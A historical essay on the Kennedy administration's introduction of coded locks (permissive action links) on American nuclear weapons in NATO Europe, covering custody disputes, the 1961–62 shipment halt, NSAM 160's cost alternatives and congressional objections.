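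| SACEUR | Stopped only if a subordinate refuses | Stopped only if a subordinate refuses | Not stopped |

Even the weakest arrangement, with the code kept at the base, was better than relying on a guard with a rifle. If the guard hesitated for a minute, the pilot could take off with a bomb that might work unless it was locked. The lock therefore met Holifield's objection about aircraft that had already taken off, because it stayed closed in the air if nobody had opened it on the ground.

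Keeping the code at the base gives little protection against a rebel colonel, whose men could capture the American custodian along with the bomb. Whether the bomb then worked would depend on the custodian's courage, or on how quickly he could destroy the paper with the code on it. Moving the code to a distant headquarters removes this problem. It also protects against a deranged custodian, which a guard system can hardly do because the custodian is the guard.

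An American commander who believes that war has started is harder to stop, because he may hold the code himself. If he is at the regional headquarters, the code has to be held above him, by SACEUR. SACEUR could also misjudge the situation, in which case the code would have to be held in Washington. The "only if a subordinate refuses" entries in the table offer little reassurance, because a custodian who receives a properly authenticated order from SACEUR cannot tell whether the President approved it.

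The higher in the chain of command the number is held, the more likely it is not to arrive when it is needed. At the meeting with Acheson, Wiesner mentioned a four-hour communication delay at one NATO location, whose name the censors have removed. A number that takes four hours to arrive is useless for an aircraft that is supposed to leave in fifteen minutes. Stern's case, in which the commanders are dead, is an even worse problem. If the first attack kills the only people who have the number, the weapons can't be used, which is what the enemy wanted. The laboratories warned in their 1961 report that a control system must not give an enemy a way to disable a significant part of the American arsenal.

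The government could ease this conflict by releasing the number during a crisis. Wiesner pointed out that it could be given to the custodians in the field, and that readiness and control would then be what they had been before the locks. But commanders would want the number early, in the tense days when someone is most likely to act without orders, and the lock would not restrain anyone who knew it.

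Agnew recalled that one Air Force general, John Stevenson, saw a military advantage in locks whose code was held centrally. Stevenson commanded tactical forces, and he reasoned that he could spread locked weapons over many sites without worrying that someone would use them. Without the locks, he had to keep the weapons under guard in a few places.

A lock could also require more than one code. At the February meeting the strategist Albert Wohlstetter suggested giving each host country its own code, so that the host and the United States would both have to agree before anyone could use a weapon. Henry Owen of the State Department asked about requiring signals from SACEUR, the United States and the host country, and was told this was perfectly feasible. Each of the three would then have a veto, which would have given Italy the physical check that its consent agreement of January 1962 lacked.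 The veto would have worked against an American commander as well as an Italian one. But any of the three signals could fail, and any holder could refuse to send one in a real war.

Kennedy's directive of June 1962 ordered the locks but did not specify who would hold the codes. Cotter and Smith later went to Europe to help American officers devise a system for managing the codes and releasing them when the President authorized it. Two other Sandia engineers eventually replaced them because the locks' batteries and chargers had begun to cause problems.

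## Kennedy's halt on warhead shipments, 1961–62

When Kennedy took office on 20 January 1961, the coded lock was still a prototype, and allied squadrons already had American bombs under their aircraft. For almost fifteen months, his administration's main safeguard was to stop sending warheads to allied forces.

### Who stopped the shipments

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) acted first, although the National Security Archive credits the halt to Kennedy and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy. On 16 January, in his last week in office, Eisenhower had authorized the year's transfers of weapons from the AEC to the armed services. On 7 February the AEC's acting chairman told Kennedy that the commission would wait "for a reasonable period" before making the transfers, so that Kennedy could review the authorization. The AEC held little of the stockpile by then, but it still made every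 new weapon.

According to the Department of Defense history, the AEC commissioners doubted that the United States should keep sending weapons abroad, particularly to Western Europe. They also thought that moving weapons from their own storage sites to military ones was eroding civilian control. The Joint Chiefs protested that the AEC had acted on its own. At first the delay had little effect on shipments, because production was far behind schedule. After eight and a half months, the AEC had made only 49 percent of the weapons planned for the year. About half of them were battlefield and air defense weapons, and many of these were for overseas bases that lacked finished storage or a political agreement with the host country.

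Roswell Gilpatric, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, proposed a compromise on 11 April. He agreed that allied forces should get no more weapons until the administration had settled its NATO policy, but he wanted the rest of Eisenhower's program to go ahead, especially the warheads for new American long-range missiles. He also rejected the AEC's claim about civilian control. Kennedy approved these terms on 20 May. The AEC then released a first batch and held back the rest for some weeks while it asked what Kennedy meant by keeping a "substantial reserve" in its storage sites.

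From May 1961, the halt was Kennedy's own policy and applied only to warheads for non-US NATO forces. American units could still receive warheads.

The halt also did not affect the weapons that allied squadrons already had. Wiesner had described one alert base to Acheson in February, in the briefing that the State Department recorded. His account was much like Agnew's, except that four more guards stood outside the fence around the two armed F-84Fs and an American officer sat by a telephone in the pilots' ready room. Wiesner concluded that Holifield was partly right and that the American military had been "operating illegally", a stronger claim than the "serious doubt" in the Joint Committee's report.

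### Acheson's argument and the orders of April 1961

Kennedy issued his first orders about these weapons on 6 April 1961 in two National Security Action Memoranda (NSAMs), his White House's numbered written orders. According to an official list headed *National Security Action Memorandum*, NSAM 36 was about making nuclear weapons in NATO Europe more secure against unauthorized use, and NSAM 37 was about SACEUR's procedures for ordering their use.

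The State Department's *NATO and the Atlantic Nations* (1961), the directive that resulted from Acheson's review of NATO policy, covered the same two subjects. It required the Secretary of Defense to study how much more secure the weapons could be, including after the first of them had exploded in a war. It also called for clearer procedures for SACEUR to follow once he had political direction. Kennedy approved the directive on 21 April, after Bundy had revised several paragraphs. The two orders, which were part of the same policy, had gone out two weeks earlier.

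Holifield objected to loose custody mainly because the law forbade foreign possession. Acheson's reason was strategic, and his argument had four steps:

1. NATO should prepare first for the likelier kinds of war in Europe, which would begin without nuclear weapons and without a massive conventional attack.
2. Conventional forces should halt a Soviet advance long enough for Moscow to see the risk of going further. The war will stay limited during that time only if nobody uses a nuclear weapon, or if the President chooses a few uses deliberately.
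3. Units in the field already have nuclear weapons. If the safeguards are weak, a unit that is cut off or about to be overrun may fire before the President has decided anything.
4. The President therefore cannot carry out this strategy without effective safeguards, however many conventional troops NATO has.

The second step is the most open to dispute. Wiesner told Acheson that any use of tactical nuclear weapons in Europe was bound to escalate. Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara was nearly as doubtful when he spoke to the allies at Athens in May 1962. As quoted in *Memorandum from Maj. Smith to Gen. Goodpaster, February 6*, he called a very limited demonstration "a next-to-last option we cannot dismiss", but thought its chances of success were not high. If Wiesner was right, Acheson's hope of selective nuclear use was mistaken, but the case for safeguards was even stronger, because one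 unauthorized shot could start a general war.

According to the Department of Defense history, Acheson's group recommended that local commanders be forbidden to use nuclear weapons "even in self defense" without authority from the President or someone he had delegated it to. A unit could lose its position and its warheads while it waited for that authority. Holifield's subcommittee had complained about this risk to NATO troops on the border. The Joint Chiefs did not readily accept the group's proposals and replied that NATO's existing strategy already allowed for a flexible response.

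The directive shows why Acheson's group might have wanted such a strict rule. It advised the President to make clear that he would order nuclear use if NATO's European forces came under unmistakable nuclear attack, or if conventional forces were about to overwhelm them. A commander who could see only a few miles of the front could easily believe the second condition had been met if his own unit was collapsing.

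The directive also called an American veto over allied use most important and said the bulk of American nuclear power had to be free of anyone else's veto. But it accepted that another party might have a veto over the weapons in Europe, which it described as not contrary to American interests. Three months later, the State Department was nevertheless resisting Italy's request for a consent clause.

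### American commanders who might not wait

Acheson's argument applies to a unit of any nationality. An American artillery battery could ruin a limited war as easily as a German one, and the American battery had no foreign custodian to stop it.

John Pender, the State Department lawyer who reviewed the Pentagon's plans for locks, listed three dangers in his memorandum *Atomic Stockpiles* (1961). First, a local American commander who knows that his communications are poor might decide that he "cannot take the chance of waiting" and fire too early. Second, an order to fire might arrive after the enemy has destroyed the unit's weapons. Third, allied personnel might seize a weapon and use it.

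Pender thought an electronic lock could deal with the first and third dangers, and perhaps help with the second, since opening the lock could also serve as the signal to fire. In principle, the President himself could then control the final arming of the weapons. But Stern, who had proposed the electronic lock, thought it was some years away. A mechanical lock could be ready sooner but would do little about "our own commanders".

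The Joint Chiefs had written their own paper about custody. By Pender's summary, they thought readiness made absolute security impossible, and that the military should weigh readiness against trust within NATO, American law and international politics. Pender disagreed. He thought the military should say what readiness required, other departments should judge the effects in their own fields, and the President should settle any disagreement. He pointed out that the Chiefs had justified an armed alert for some Turkish forces on political grounds without asking the State Department.

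Pender was most disturbed by the impression that units in the field would use their weapons "almost automatically when they consider they are under attack", without waiting for the President. The Chiefs' paper is missing from the released copy of the memorandum (Rizzuto and Kelly, 2018), so the claim rests on Pender's reading of its tone. He was also arguing for a larger role for his own department. But Stern had heard much the same from officers in the United States. Acheson's group also proposed a ban on firing in self-defense, which it would have had less reason to do if every commander already understood that he had to wait.

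By the summer of 1961 the administration feared both that an ally might seize or misuse American warheads and that American units might fire them too early. Its halt on shipments limited the number of warheads an ally could seize or misuse, but American units continued to receive weapons.

### The Berlin crisis and the Partridge report

After the Berlin Wall went up in August 1961, American officials wondered what the Soviet Union would do next. West Berlin lay inside East Germany, so any fight over it would probably begin with small conventional forces, the kind of war Acheson had described. According to the National Security Archive, some of Kennedy's staff thought the Pentagon's war plans would be catastrophic and proposed a limited surprise attack on the Soviet Union if the fighting spread. Kennedy knew of the proposal but was more interested in ways to avoid using nuclear weapons.

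On 31 August he asked McNamara to have Partridge's task force on command and control urgently study how to strengthen control over nuclear weapons in NATO Europe during the crisis. He mentioned custody, communications and deployment (which units should have the weapons). McNamara sent him a preliminary report on 7 October. Secretary of State Dean Rusk responded to it in a memorandum to Kennedy, *NATO Nuclear Safeguards*, which OpEdNews dates to 31 October.

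The task force found fault mainly with the custody arrangements for allied forces. It reported that American field commanders now had orders not to fire a nuclear weapon, or make final preparations to fire one, without specific authority from Norstad as commander of American forces in Europe. The order resembled Acheson's recommendation, but the authority had to come from Norstad, and the order could restrain only commanders who chose to obey it. Once the permissive link was ready, custodians would receive the combination only after firing had been authorized. The task force wanted the Pentagon and the AEC to give the device priority because it would take several months to develop and produce.

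The task force also feared that NATO's headquarters and communications were so vulnerable that an attack could destroy the weapons before anyone had authorized their use. This second danger on Pender's list made the first one worse, because a commander who expects to lose contact with headquarters has a reason to fire early. Better communications would therefore reduce both the risk of losing the weapons unused and the risk of someone using them without permission.

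Rusk's complaint in the memorandum was about deployment, which is narrower than the general neglect of weapons security that OpEdNews describes. The report covered deployment in one sentence, in which Partridge judged from "limited inspections" that Norstad's arrangements were appropriate. According to *NATO Nuclear Safeguards*, the task force added that sentence after someone pointed out that the first draft lacked it. Task force members indicated that they had not focused on deployment during their trip to Europe.

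Where the weapons were deployed mattered because a unit far behind the front had less reason to fire in haste. Norstad had told Kennedy that he wanted to keep nuclear weapons away from front-line units, which might feel driven to use them before the enemy destroyed or captured them. At other times he had spoken of giving the weapons to special units under the highest practicable level of command. Acheson had recommended studying both ideas, but members of the task force knew of nothing that had been done or was planned to carry out either.

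Rusk attached a letter for Kennedy to sign, asking McNamara whether Norstad's idea should affect the supply of weapons such as the Davy Crockett to NATO forces, at least until the permissive link was available. Sandia had no lock that fitted the Davy Crockett, so the best physical safeguard available was probably to keep it away from the front, but the weapon was useful only in the hands of troops there.

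Kennedy evidently kept pressing Norstad. *National Security Action Memorandum* lists NSAM 122, a January 1962 order about Norstad's reply to Kennedy on command and control procedures.

### The end of the halt

By March 1962 the Pentagon had finished the studies that Kennedy had made a condition for resuming shipments. Gilpatric wrote to him on 16 March that the Pentagon had acted to correct the weaknesses in security, communications and custody, and that it was urgently developing a permissive link. According to the Department of Defense history, he argued for resuming shipments before the link was ready, on the grounds that the United States had promised to support these weapon systems and that withholding the warheads would be "extremely disruptive to Alliance cohesion".

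Kennedy agreed at a meeting on 6 April. NSAM 143, dated 10 April, authorized the shipments and ordered the AEC and the Pentagon to make a "maximum effort" to develop and install permissive links in nuclear weapons abroad. Kennedy reserved for himself the decision on each later dispersal to allied forces. The AEC had not agreed to release some higher-yield weapons because it feared that their design secrets would leak, and Gilpatric had proposed withholding four such versions from allied strike aircraft.

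The decision fits awkwardly with the policy of April 1961. Smith, who later reviewed that policy for General Goodpaster, concluded that it was meant to restrict the build-up of tactical nuclear weapons in Europe. But the State Department text of the directive exempted programs so far along that changing them would do serious political damage. Most of the new shipments could go through under that exemption because the allies already had the aircraft and missiles.

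### The White House briefing of 1 May 1962

Kennedy had talked with Holifield about the decision, and on 1 May the administration briefed Holifield and other senior members of the Joint Committee. *White House Briefing for Joint Committee on Atomic Energy* (1962) records that about 500 warheads were already in Europe for non-US NATO forces, divided roughly evenly between strike aircraft and battlefield weapons. The administration would send some 1,000 more: 125 for strike aircraft, 420 for the battlefield and 480 for air defense. By July the total would be about 1,580, roughly three times as many as before.

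Gilpatric described the conditions that Kennedy had attached:

- Allied forces would get only the lower-yield versions of two-stage weapons, in which one nuclear explosion sets off a second.
- The administration would review all the dispersals in light of later decisions on NATO strategy.
- Permissive links would have top priority, beginning with the Jupiter.
- Turkish strike aircraft would get no nuclear weapons for the time being.
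- Neither American nor allied aircraft on quick reaction alert would carry two-stage weapons.

The last condition was the only one that also restrained American forces. The committee members were content to keep the largest bombs off allied alert aircraft but disliked the idea of keeping them off American ones.

Gilpatric told Holifield that the permissive links would not be installed before the shipments went forward. Glenn Seaborg, the AEC's chairman, thought technicians could start installing them on the Jupiter later that summer and finish by the end of the year or the following fall. Strike aircraft weapons and two types of Army missile would follow. Many of the new warheads would therefore spend a year or more in Europe without locks, under the kind of custody that had led the administration to stop shipments.

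Holifield asked whether the reasons for resuming shipments were mainly military or diplomatic. Gilpatric said they were both. Norstad wanted his own forces to be able to hit Soviet targets, even though American forces outside his command already covered many of them. The United States also could not ask the Germans to build twelve divisions and defend a large part of the front without the weapons their neighbors had. Gilpatric conceded that the United States should have decided about the warheads before selling the allies delivery systems. He also said that Washington could not demand more conventional troops in return.

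### Jackson's objection

Senator Henry Jackson of Washington asked whether the shipments amounted to nuclear proliferation. He thought they would hurt the chances of an agreement with the Soviet Union to keep nuclear weapons from its satellites and eventually from Communist China. He accepted that the United States had to keep its promises to supply warheads for ground-launched missiles. But he wanted allied strike aircraft to carry only conventional bombs and American aircraft to do the nuclear bombing. He also expected the Europeans to use the shipments as an excuse for not building up their conventional forces.

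Bundy replied that breaking these commitments would make the Europeans doubt that the United States would defend them. He argued that the alliance had to keep a single nuclear position or it might break up into separate national nuclear forces. On this view, the shipments were a way to prevent proliferation. He added that, according to American intelligence, the Soviet government knew about the weapons and accepted American custody "as a fact".

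Their disagreement depended partly on what counts as proliferation. Jackson focused on what an ally would physically have (a suitable aircraft, a trained pilot and a bomb on the base), while Bundy focused on who had the right to release the bomb. The strength of Bundy's answer therefore depended on how well American custody worked, and the administration admitted at the same meeting that custody needed improvement. When a committee staff member asked about publicizing the arrangements for alert aircraft, officials said that details should wait until the permissive link had "made US custody more effective".

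Bundy's political argument was stronger. The allies had bought or were building the aircraft because Washington had encouraged them to, and he said no senior NATO officer thought their new F-104 fighter-bombers should have a conventional role. Jackson's plan would also have stopped only the 125 warheads for strike aircraft, about an eighth of the shipment, though these were the kind of weapon that had particularly worried Holifield at the alert bases.

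Holifield asked whether a proposed NATO missile force would again leave the committee with commitments that it disliked but felt compelled to honor. Bundy said that the committee might have a problem in a year, but not a commitment. The committee did not ask the administration to hold up the shipments.

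## The presidential directive of June 1962

National Security Action Memorandum 160, dated 6 June 1962, went beyond the plan that officials had described at the White House briefing of 1 May. In it, Kennedy committed the government to buy locks for all nuclear weapons "now dispersed and to be dispersed to NATO commands", including those that American forces held for their own use.

The White House order has four short paragraphs. Kennedy first adopted "Alternative 5" from Wiesner's memorandum of 29 May. He then asked for a supplement to the Atomic Energy Commission's budget, told McNamara to submit a schedule for installing the locks, and ordered urgent research on more advanced ones. He did not explain why he chose Alternative 5. The best evidence of his reasons is the memorandum, which also describes the four cheaper programs he turned down.

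The June order removed an ambiguity in Kennedy's April order, NSAM 143, about American-held weapons. According to the Department of Defense history, NSAM 143 directed the AEC to produce locks for weapons "dispersed in support of non-US NATO forces". It also called for locks on weapons "deployed abroad", which could have included those held by American forces.

### Wiesner's four objectives

Wiesner thought the choice of weapons depended on what the locks were for. He listed four possible objectives, each technically harder than the one before:

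1. Safeguard the weapons against a deranged individual (in his words, "an individual psychotic").
2. Meet the legal and political requirements of American control.
3. Prevent unauthorized use by American or allied forces during high tension or actual combat.
4. Make sure that nobody could use a weapon that an organized group or a foreign power had seized by force.

Wiesner believed that existing safeguards at least partly protected against a deranged individual. He did not name these safeguards, but probably meant the two-man rule and better screening of custodians. He expected the locks to add "further (and probably decisive)" protection. This is the easiest threat for a lock to stop because someone acting alone has little time and few tools, and is unlikely to know the combination.

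He considered the legal and political requirements outside his review and declined to say whether the locks would meet them. An engineer could hardly have settled the matter, because Senator Anderson objected to placing the bomb under an allied aircraft at all.

In July 1962 General Maxwell Taylor, Kennedy's military adviser in the White House, sent the President the conclusions of a staff study of who could release American weapons (*Memorandum from Gen. Taylor to President Kennedy, July 21*). The study found that the law let the President make weapons available to an American commander in peacetime "while withholding the actual decision to use them". A lock could enforce that distinction physically, because the commander could have the weapon while someone above him kept the combination. Without a lock, only the commander's obedience kept the decision with the President.

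The same study found that, after the President released the weapons, SACEUR was to direct their use on the authority of NATO's council or of the member governments, but nobody had officially defined how the council would decide. A lock could therefore enforce an American decision more easily than an allied one.

In October Kennedy dealt with part of the political problem with a separate order, NSAM 197. It required the Pentagon to get his approval in principle before it shared secret weapons data with an ally, supplied aircraft or missiles for nuclear use, or moved warheads to support them. Gilpatric had admitted in May that the United States had sold the delivery systems before deciding about the warheads.

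Wiesner was more confident about unauthorized use by soldiers. He wrote that the available equipment "would certainly deter" it during high tension or combat. He was right not to claim that the equipment would make it impossible, since the government might release the number in a crisis.

The locks could not fully protect a weapon that a foreign power had seized. That would require the self-destroying weapons on which Wiesner wanted more research. He therefore started with the best equipment available and asked what it could do, rather than choosing an objective and looking for equipment to meet it.

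### Taylor's visit to the laboratories

Taylor had noticed the same problem when he visited the AEC's installations. His *Work Being Done on the Permissive Link* (1962) described two projects with very different aims. Sandia was working on a fairly simple combination lock, mainly for the Jupiters, and he expected it to be ready "next fall". The lock would not protect against tampering or sabotage, and someone who knew how to take the warhead apart could get past it in two to four hours.

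A delay of that length would stop a pilot in flight but not a host government. A rebel colonel would need a weapons technician and a few undisturbed hours to bypass the lock, so it would help only if loyal forces could retake the base quickly.

The American guards could also use the delay to destroy the weapons. By 1961, Stevens writes, they had a procedure for fastening explosive charges to the weapons' outer casings and setting off the charges just before an enemy overran the site. Burning the weapons was a last resort. But if rebels had already captured the guards, the delay would be of little use unless help arrived.

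The Sandia switch was also noisy, and its designers worried that someone could work out the code by listening to it. The National Security Agency, which makes and breaks codes, tried to pick a prototype for about two weeks and failed. John Kane, an engineer in the division that had built the switch, was not satisfied with this result, and after some unusual experiments he found a way to pick the switch. Kane knew the mechanism far better than a pilot or a host government would have. Stevens does not say how long Kane needed or exactly when he succeeded.

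According to Taylor, the Livermore scientists working on tamper-resistant weapons were considering the threats of an ally seizing a weapon, a psychotic trying to fire one, sabotage, and the theft of a complete weapon. Their system would take several years to perfect and would need a special communications network to get the code to the weapon in time. Engineers could build it into new weapons but not add it to old ones.

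Wiesner's list covers a sane American commander who decides not to wait for the President, since it refers to "our own or allied military forces", but Taylor's does not. Taylor was summarizing what the Livermore scientists had told him, so the omission may not reflect his own view. But a lock designed only for the dangers on his list could leave the code with the nearest American officer, in which case it would not restrain him.

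Taylor worried most that the scientists were working on their own initiative and setting their own objectives. He wanted the government to tell them how well the devices had to perform, how much time they had, which weapons to protect, and where in the chain of command someone would hold the code.

His memorandum probably predates Kennedy's order, because he treats the choice of weapons as undecided. The order settled that choice, and Wiesner's memorandum supplied target dates. Neither document resolved the other two questions. According to Stevens, when Sandia expanded its work on advanced locks in 1963, the engineers still had no performance specification to design or test against, and nobody had defined the threats. They also did not know who would hold the code, so they could not tell whether a lock had to stop an American commander.

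### Five programs and their costs

Wiesner saw three decisions for Kennedy to make. The locks could go on all the weapons in Europe or only on the most dangerous, meaning those with quick reaction, high yield and long range. They could go on American-held weapons too or only on those for allied forces. And they could cover Britain too or only the Continent. At Wiesner's request, the AEC estimated the time and cost of five programs, all on a crash basis. The table gives the figures in the White House copy of his memorandum. Each program includes all the weapons in the one above it.

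| Alternative | Weapons covered | Estimated completion | Total cost ($ millions) | Cost in fiscal year 1963 ($ millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jupiter warheads in Italy and Turkey, and bombs for allied aircraft normally on quick reaction alert (four per squadron) | June 1963 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| 2 | All weapons for allied forces, except those for British aircraft and missiles based in Britain | October 1963 | 8.1 | 7.8 |
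| 3 | All weapons for allied forces, including those for British aircraft and missiles based in Britain | December 1963 | 10.2 | 8.7 |
| 4 | The above, plus weapons for American forces committed to NATO, except American aircraft and missiles based in Britain | March 1964 | 15.2 | 10.7 |
| 5 | The above, plus weapons for American forces in Britain and for attack aircraft on carriers in European waters | August 1964 | 23.4 | 10.7 |

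Alternative 1 would have covered the Jupiters and alert aircraft that had alarmed Holifield in 1960, for an eighth of what Kennedy agreed to spend. Alternative 3 would have covered every American weapon intended for allied forces. Extending the program further, to all American forces in NATO, added eight months and $13.2 million, more than half the total cost.

The estimates were based on the AEC using the hardware then available, which included nothing for the Davy Crockett and only safes for the other short-range weapons. The program therefore could not at first do all that the phrase "all nuclear weapons" implied.

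### Why lock American weapons?

One explanation is that Kennedy feared American commanders as well as allied ones. Acheson's strategy required restraint from both American and allied units, and Wiesner named American forces in his list of objectives. Four months after the directive, Kennedy discussed with Nitze whether the Americans at the Turkish missile sites might fire too soon, which shows that he took the danger seriously.

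The carriers are the strongest evidence for this explanation. No allied soldiers guarded the bombs on an American carrier, no allied pilot flew its aircraft, and no host government could send troops aboard. A lock on those bombs would mainly restrain Americans. The person restrained might have been a deranged individual rather than a commander, but Wiesner thought existing safeguards already partly addressed that risk.

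Kennedy's order covered only weapons for NATO commands, which is surprising if he distrusted American commanders in general. It did not apply to American weapons in the Pacific or long-range missiles in the United States. In August 1963 the Pentagon was still putting off a decision on locks for the Minuteman missile until it had considered a feasibility report, according to the Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963). Technical problems may explain that delay, but they do not explain why an order about bombs and short-range missiles was limited to NATO. Kennedy was probably more worried about the American officers who might have to fight a limited war in Europe than about American officers everywhere.

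Tact may also explain why American weapons were to have locks. If only the weapons for allied forces had them, the allies could conclude that Washington did not trust them. Kennedy was aware of this difficulty and told McNamara to consult Rusk, when drawing up the schedule, about the "political problems" that arose because some of the weapons were for American forces and others for allies. Locks on American weapons might also reassure a host government that feared a rash American commander. Italy had reason for that fear when it asked for a say over American weapons on its soil.

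Tact helps explain why Kennedy preferred Alternative 5 to Alternative 4. Alternative 4 would have put locks on the American bombs for British aircraft in Britain but not on those for American aircraft there, a difference the British would almost certainly have noticed. But tact does not explain well why he chose to include locks for the weapons on carriers, since he could have treated the forces based in Britain equally without paying for locks at sea.

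The third explanation is that the extra locks were cheap. Wiesner thought the whole program cost little enough for Kennedy to decide on policy grounds alone. If Alternative 3 covered the roughly 1,580 warheads that the administration expected allied forces to have by July, it would have cost about $6,500 per warhead. In the first year, Alternative 5 cost only $2 million more than Alternative 3 and no more than Alternative 4.

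The low price made locks on American weapons easier to approve, but it was not a reason to install them. Including American weapons more than doubled the program's total cost. The AEC's engineers also had limited time, and the allied weapons that had caused the dispute with Congress still had no locks.

In the order, Kennedy committed to "procure" the locks but reserved the right to approve the schedule for installing them. He could therefore buy enough for every weapon without yet deciding to install them all. This also suggests that his choice of Alternative 5 is somewhat weaker evidence that he was determined to restrain American forces.

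Kennedy was also in no hurry to give American forces more weapons. On the day he signed NSAM 160, Gilpatric asked him to approve a new plan for moving weapons out of AEC storage, in which all the increases were for American units. The White House asked for more detail in August, and Kennedy rejected the plan on 26 December. The rejection shows that he would not let the military decide how many weapons American forces held. It is weak evidence of whether he trusted his commanders, because his stated reason was that a new plan was due soon, and Bundy was worried about political commitments.

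Fear of unauthorized American use is the best single explanation for the order's breadth, mainly because of the carriers. The State Department probably also favored a broad order because it was more tactful. Both motives were compatible with Kennedy's distrust of the allies, and the weapons in their hands were still the first to get locks.

### From the order to the schedule

Congress provided the money quickly. Wiesner had proposed asking it for authority to commit the full cost at once, although the AEC would spend less than half of it in the first year. Stevens puts the supplementary appropriation at $23 million, which matches the estimate for Alternative 5.

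The Joint Chiefs sent McNamara an installation schedule on 11 August. In September Lemnitzer (1962) sent Bundy the scripts of a recent staff briefing. *Joint Chiefs of Staff Briefing NATO Nuclear Capabilities and Problem Areas* twice called the installation of the devices "possible", a word Kennedy's order had not used. Work was apparently to begin in October, and McNamara had almost finished considering the schedule.

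The briefing also reported that two Sandia technicians had joined a survey of NATO's weapons, and that as a result the laboratory had developed and demonstrated another device in six weeks. Censors have removed the description of what the device did.

The locks would also depend on communications, and McNamara had ordered a study of the links between the American headquarters in Europe and every nuclear weapon site there. The headquarters was to send the sites simulated release messages at random and without warning, then report what went wrong. This was a sensible test, because a site that could not reliably receive an order to fire could not reliably receive an unlocking code either. The staff expected the results by 1 October.

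The coding equipment plugged into the early locks on the warheads, according to a photograph caption in the Sandia National Laboratories history. After a base received the number, a crew therefore had to take the equipment to each weapon, and a base with many weapons would need either several crews or more time.

The Cuban missile crisis began before the program had accomplished much. On 25 October, three days after announcing the blockade, Kennedy issued NSAM 199, which lifted part of an earlier restriction and allowed certain weapons on NATO's alert aircraft. Censors have removed the details, but the restriction was probably the ban on two-stage bombs that Gilpatric had described in May. If so, Kennedy allowed more powerful bombs onto the alert aircraft when few if any of those aircraft could have had locked weapons.

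The Jupiters had the highest priority but benefited least. Missile kits arrived about seven months after the AEC authorized the money. If the AEC authorized it after Kennedy's April order, the first kits would have reached the custodians in November at the earliest, after the Cuban missile crisis. If it waited until after the June order, they would have arrived in January 1963. Crews began dismantling the missiles in April 1963, two months before the AEC's target date for locking them all.

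### Highest national priority

On 22 March 1963 the administration gave the locks the highest national priority, which normally gave a program first claim on scarce materials and factory capacity. The catalogue lists the order, NSAM 230, as the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963). By then the government was using the later name, permissive action link (PAL).

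Such an order can mean that a program is important, late, or both. The "maximum effort" Kennedy demanded in April 1962 had evidently not guaranteed the AEC what it needed. With the Jupiters about to be withdrawn, the bombs on alert aircraft had become the most urgent part of the program.

Kennedy also wanted to know how people would handle the locks. On 13 November 1963, in NSAM 272, Kennedy (1963) approved procedures for writing the safety rules for nuclear weapons. He asked McNamara and Seaborg for a summary of the general rules and of the procedures for permissive links. He made this request seventeen months after ordering the locks and nine days before his death.

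President Johnson kept the policy. In June 1964 his NSAM 305 authorized more weapons overseas for American forces, subject to the rules on locks in NSAM 160. This confirms that the government still understood Kennedy's order to cover American-held weapons.

The AEC estimated that technicians would finish the whole program in August 1964. The Department of Defense's *Letter to McGeorge Bundy from the Deputy Secretary of Defense* (1964), sent on 22 July, contained modified installation schedules for various weapons. Censors have removed parts of the schedules, but officials would not have needed to revise them if the work had been nearly complete.

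That December, William J. Howard described the program's status to a presidential panel on the spread of nuclear weapons (*Briefing to the Gilpatric Committee by William J. Howard*, 1964). He also described a process that used two teams to manage the codes, presumably to keep either team from unlocking a weapon by itself, as the two-man rule did for individuals. Howard listed preventing deliberate firing without orders separately from preventing accidents, so the distinction Sandia's engineers had insisted on was now part of official safety standards.

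### What had locks by 1965

Johnson's next order on the subject, NSAM 334 of 1 June 1965, shows that the work was still unfinished. The order called for locks in the weapons of both American and allied forces "at the earliest practicable date", with priority for weapons on quick reaction alert, according to the Department of Defense history. The AEC had hoped to finish fitting locks to the allied alert bombs two years earlier.

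This does not prove that the alert bombs still had no locks. The order also covered American alert aircraft and applied to weapons that had not yet reached Europe. New types of bomb were replacing old ones, and each new type needed a lock that fitted it. The released records do not include a count of locked weapons for any date in these years, so they cannot show what proportion had locks.

The program also had to keep up with a growing stockpile. In May 1965 McNamara told the allies that there were more than 5,900 American nuclear weapons in Western Europe, including 1,240 bombs, 2,400 tactical missiles and 975 artillery shells. He planned to send about 1,800 more over the next year, which would bring the total to roughly twice what it had been when Kennedy took office. By September 1966 the total was close to 7,000. Even if technicians had fitted locks at the rate the AEC expected in 1962,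 some weapons would still have lacked them.

Johnson's order was narrower than Kennedy's in one respect. It referred to weapons for NATO commands "in Continental Europe", and so left out Britain and the carriers, the two additions that had distinguished Alternative 5 from Alternative 4. The government had probably given up or postponed the locks for Britain and the carriers, the part of the program that most clearly applied to Americans. It is unlikely to have finished them already, because it was still giving priority to the alert aircraft.

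Research on protecting weapons from seizure by a foreign power went further than deployment. After Kennedy called for research, Sandia developed systems meant to disable a weapon if someone tried to bypass the lock. It set up a group of engineers to try to defeat its own designs, and from 1963 to 1965 it paid two outside contractors to do the same. Stevens writes that Sandia had completed advanced development by the end of this effort and put the technology aside until a customer asked for it.

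## Congress and the Joint Chiefs object to locking American-held weapons

In February 1961, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy urged the government to adopt locks. By the summer of 1962, the administration was asking Congress for the money to build them, and Chet Holifield, now the committee's chairman, thought Kennedy had taken the idea too far. On 18 September he explained why to General Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, who was about to leave for Paris to become SACEUR.

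### Locks for allied bases but not for ships

The closed session lasted an hour and a quarter, and all five members of the 1960 tour attended. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's transcript, *Executive Session* (1962), shows that Holifield began with the locks. He had planned an August hearing on what he called the "Prescribed Action Link", a term that supports Stevens's account of the original name. House business had delayed the hearing, and officials from the Defense Department, the State Department and the AEC were to testify that afternoon instead.

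Holifield said the committee had wanted an electronic device, with "a master control held by our own people", because it feared espionage, sabotage, seizure and a colonels' revolt at allied bases. But he said the administration had gone "a little bit further than we had anticipated", and he objected to locks on American ships and on other weapons wholly in American hands because they might needlessly obstruct or delay operations.

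Later in the session Holifield said the committee had wanted locks used "in a discriminatory way", against saboteurs and spies, and not as a "fail safe type of thing". The Air Force's "fail safe" procedure required its bombers to turn back unless they received a further order to attack. He therefore seems to have understood that a lock could also restrain Americans, and to have rejected that use.

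The lock was more useful against seizure and revolt than against the sabotage and spying he also wanted to prevent, since saboteurs and spies did not need a working weapon.

The committee also feared a "premature decision" to put locks on every weapon system before anyone had experience with them. That was sensible, since the locks were still in development, but the AEC planned to install them in stages over about two years, so engineers would have learned from the first ones before they finished the last.

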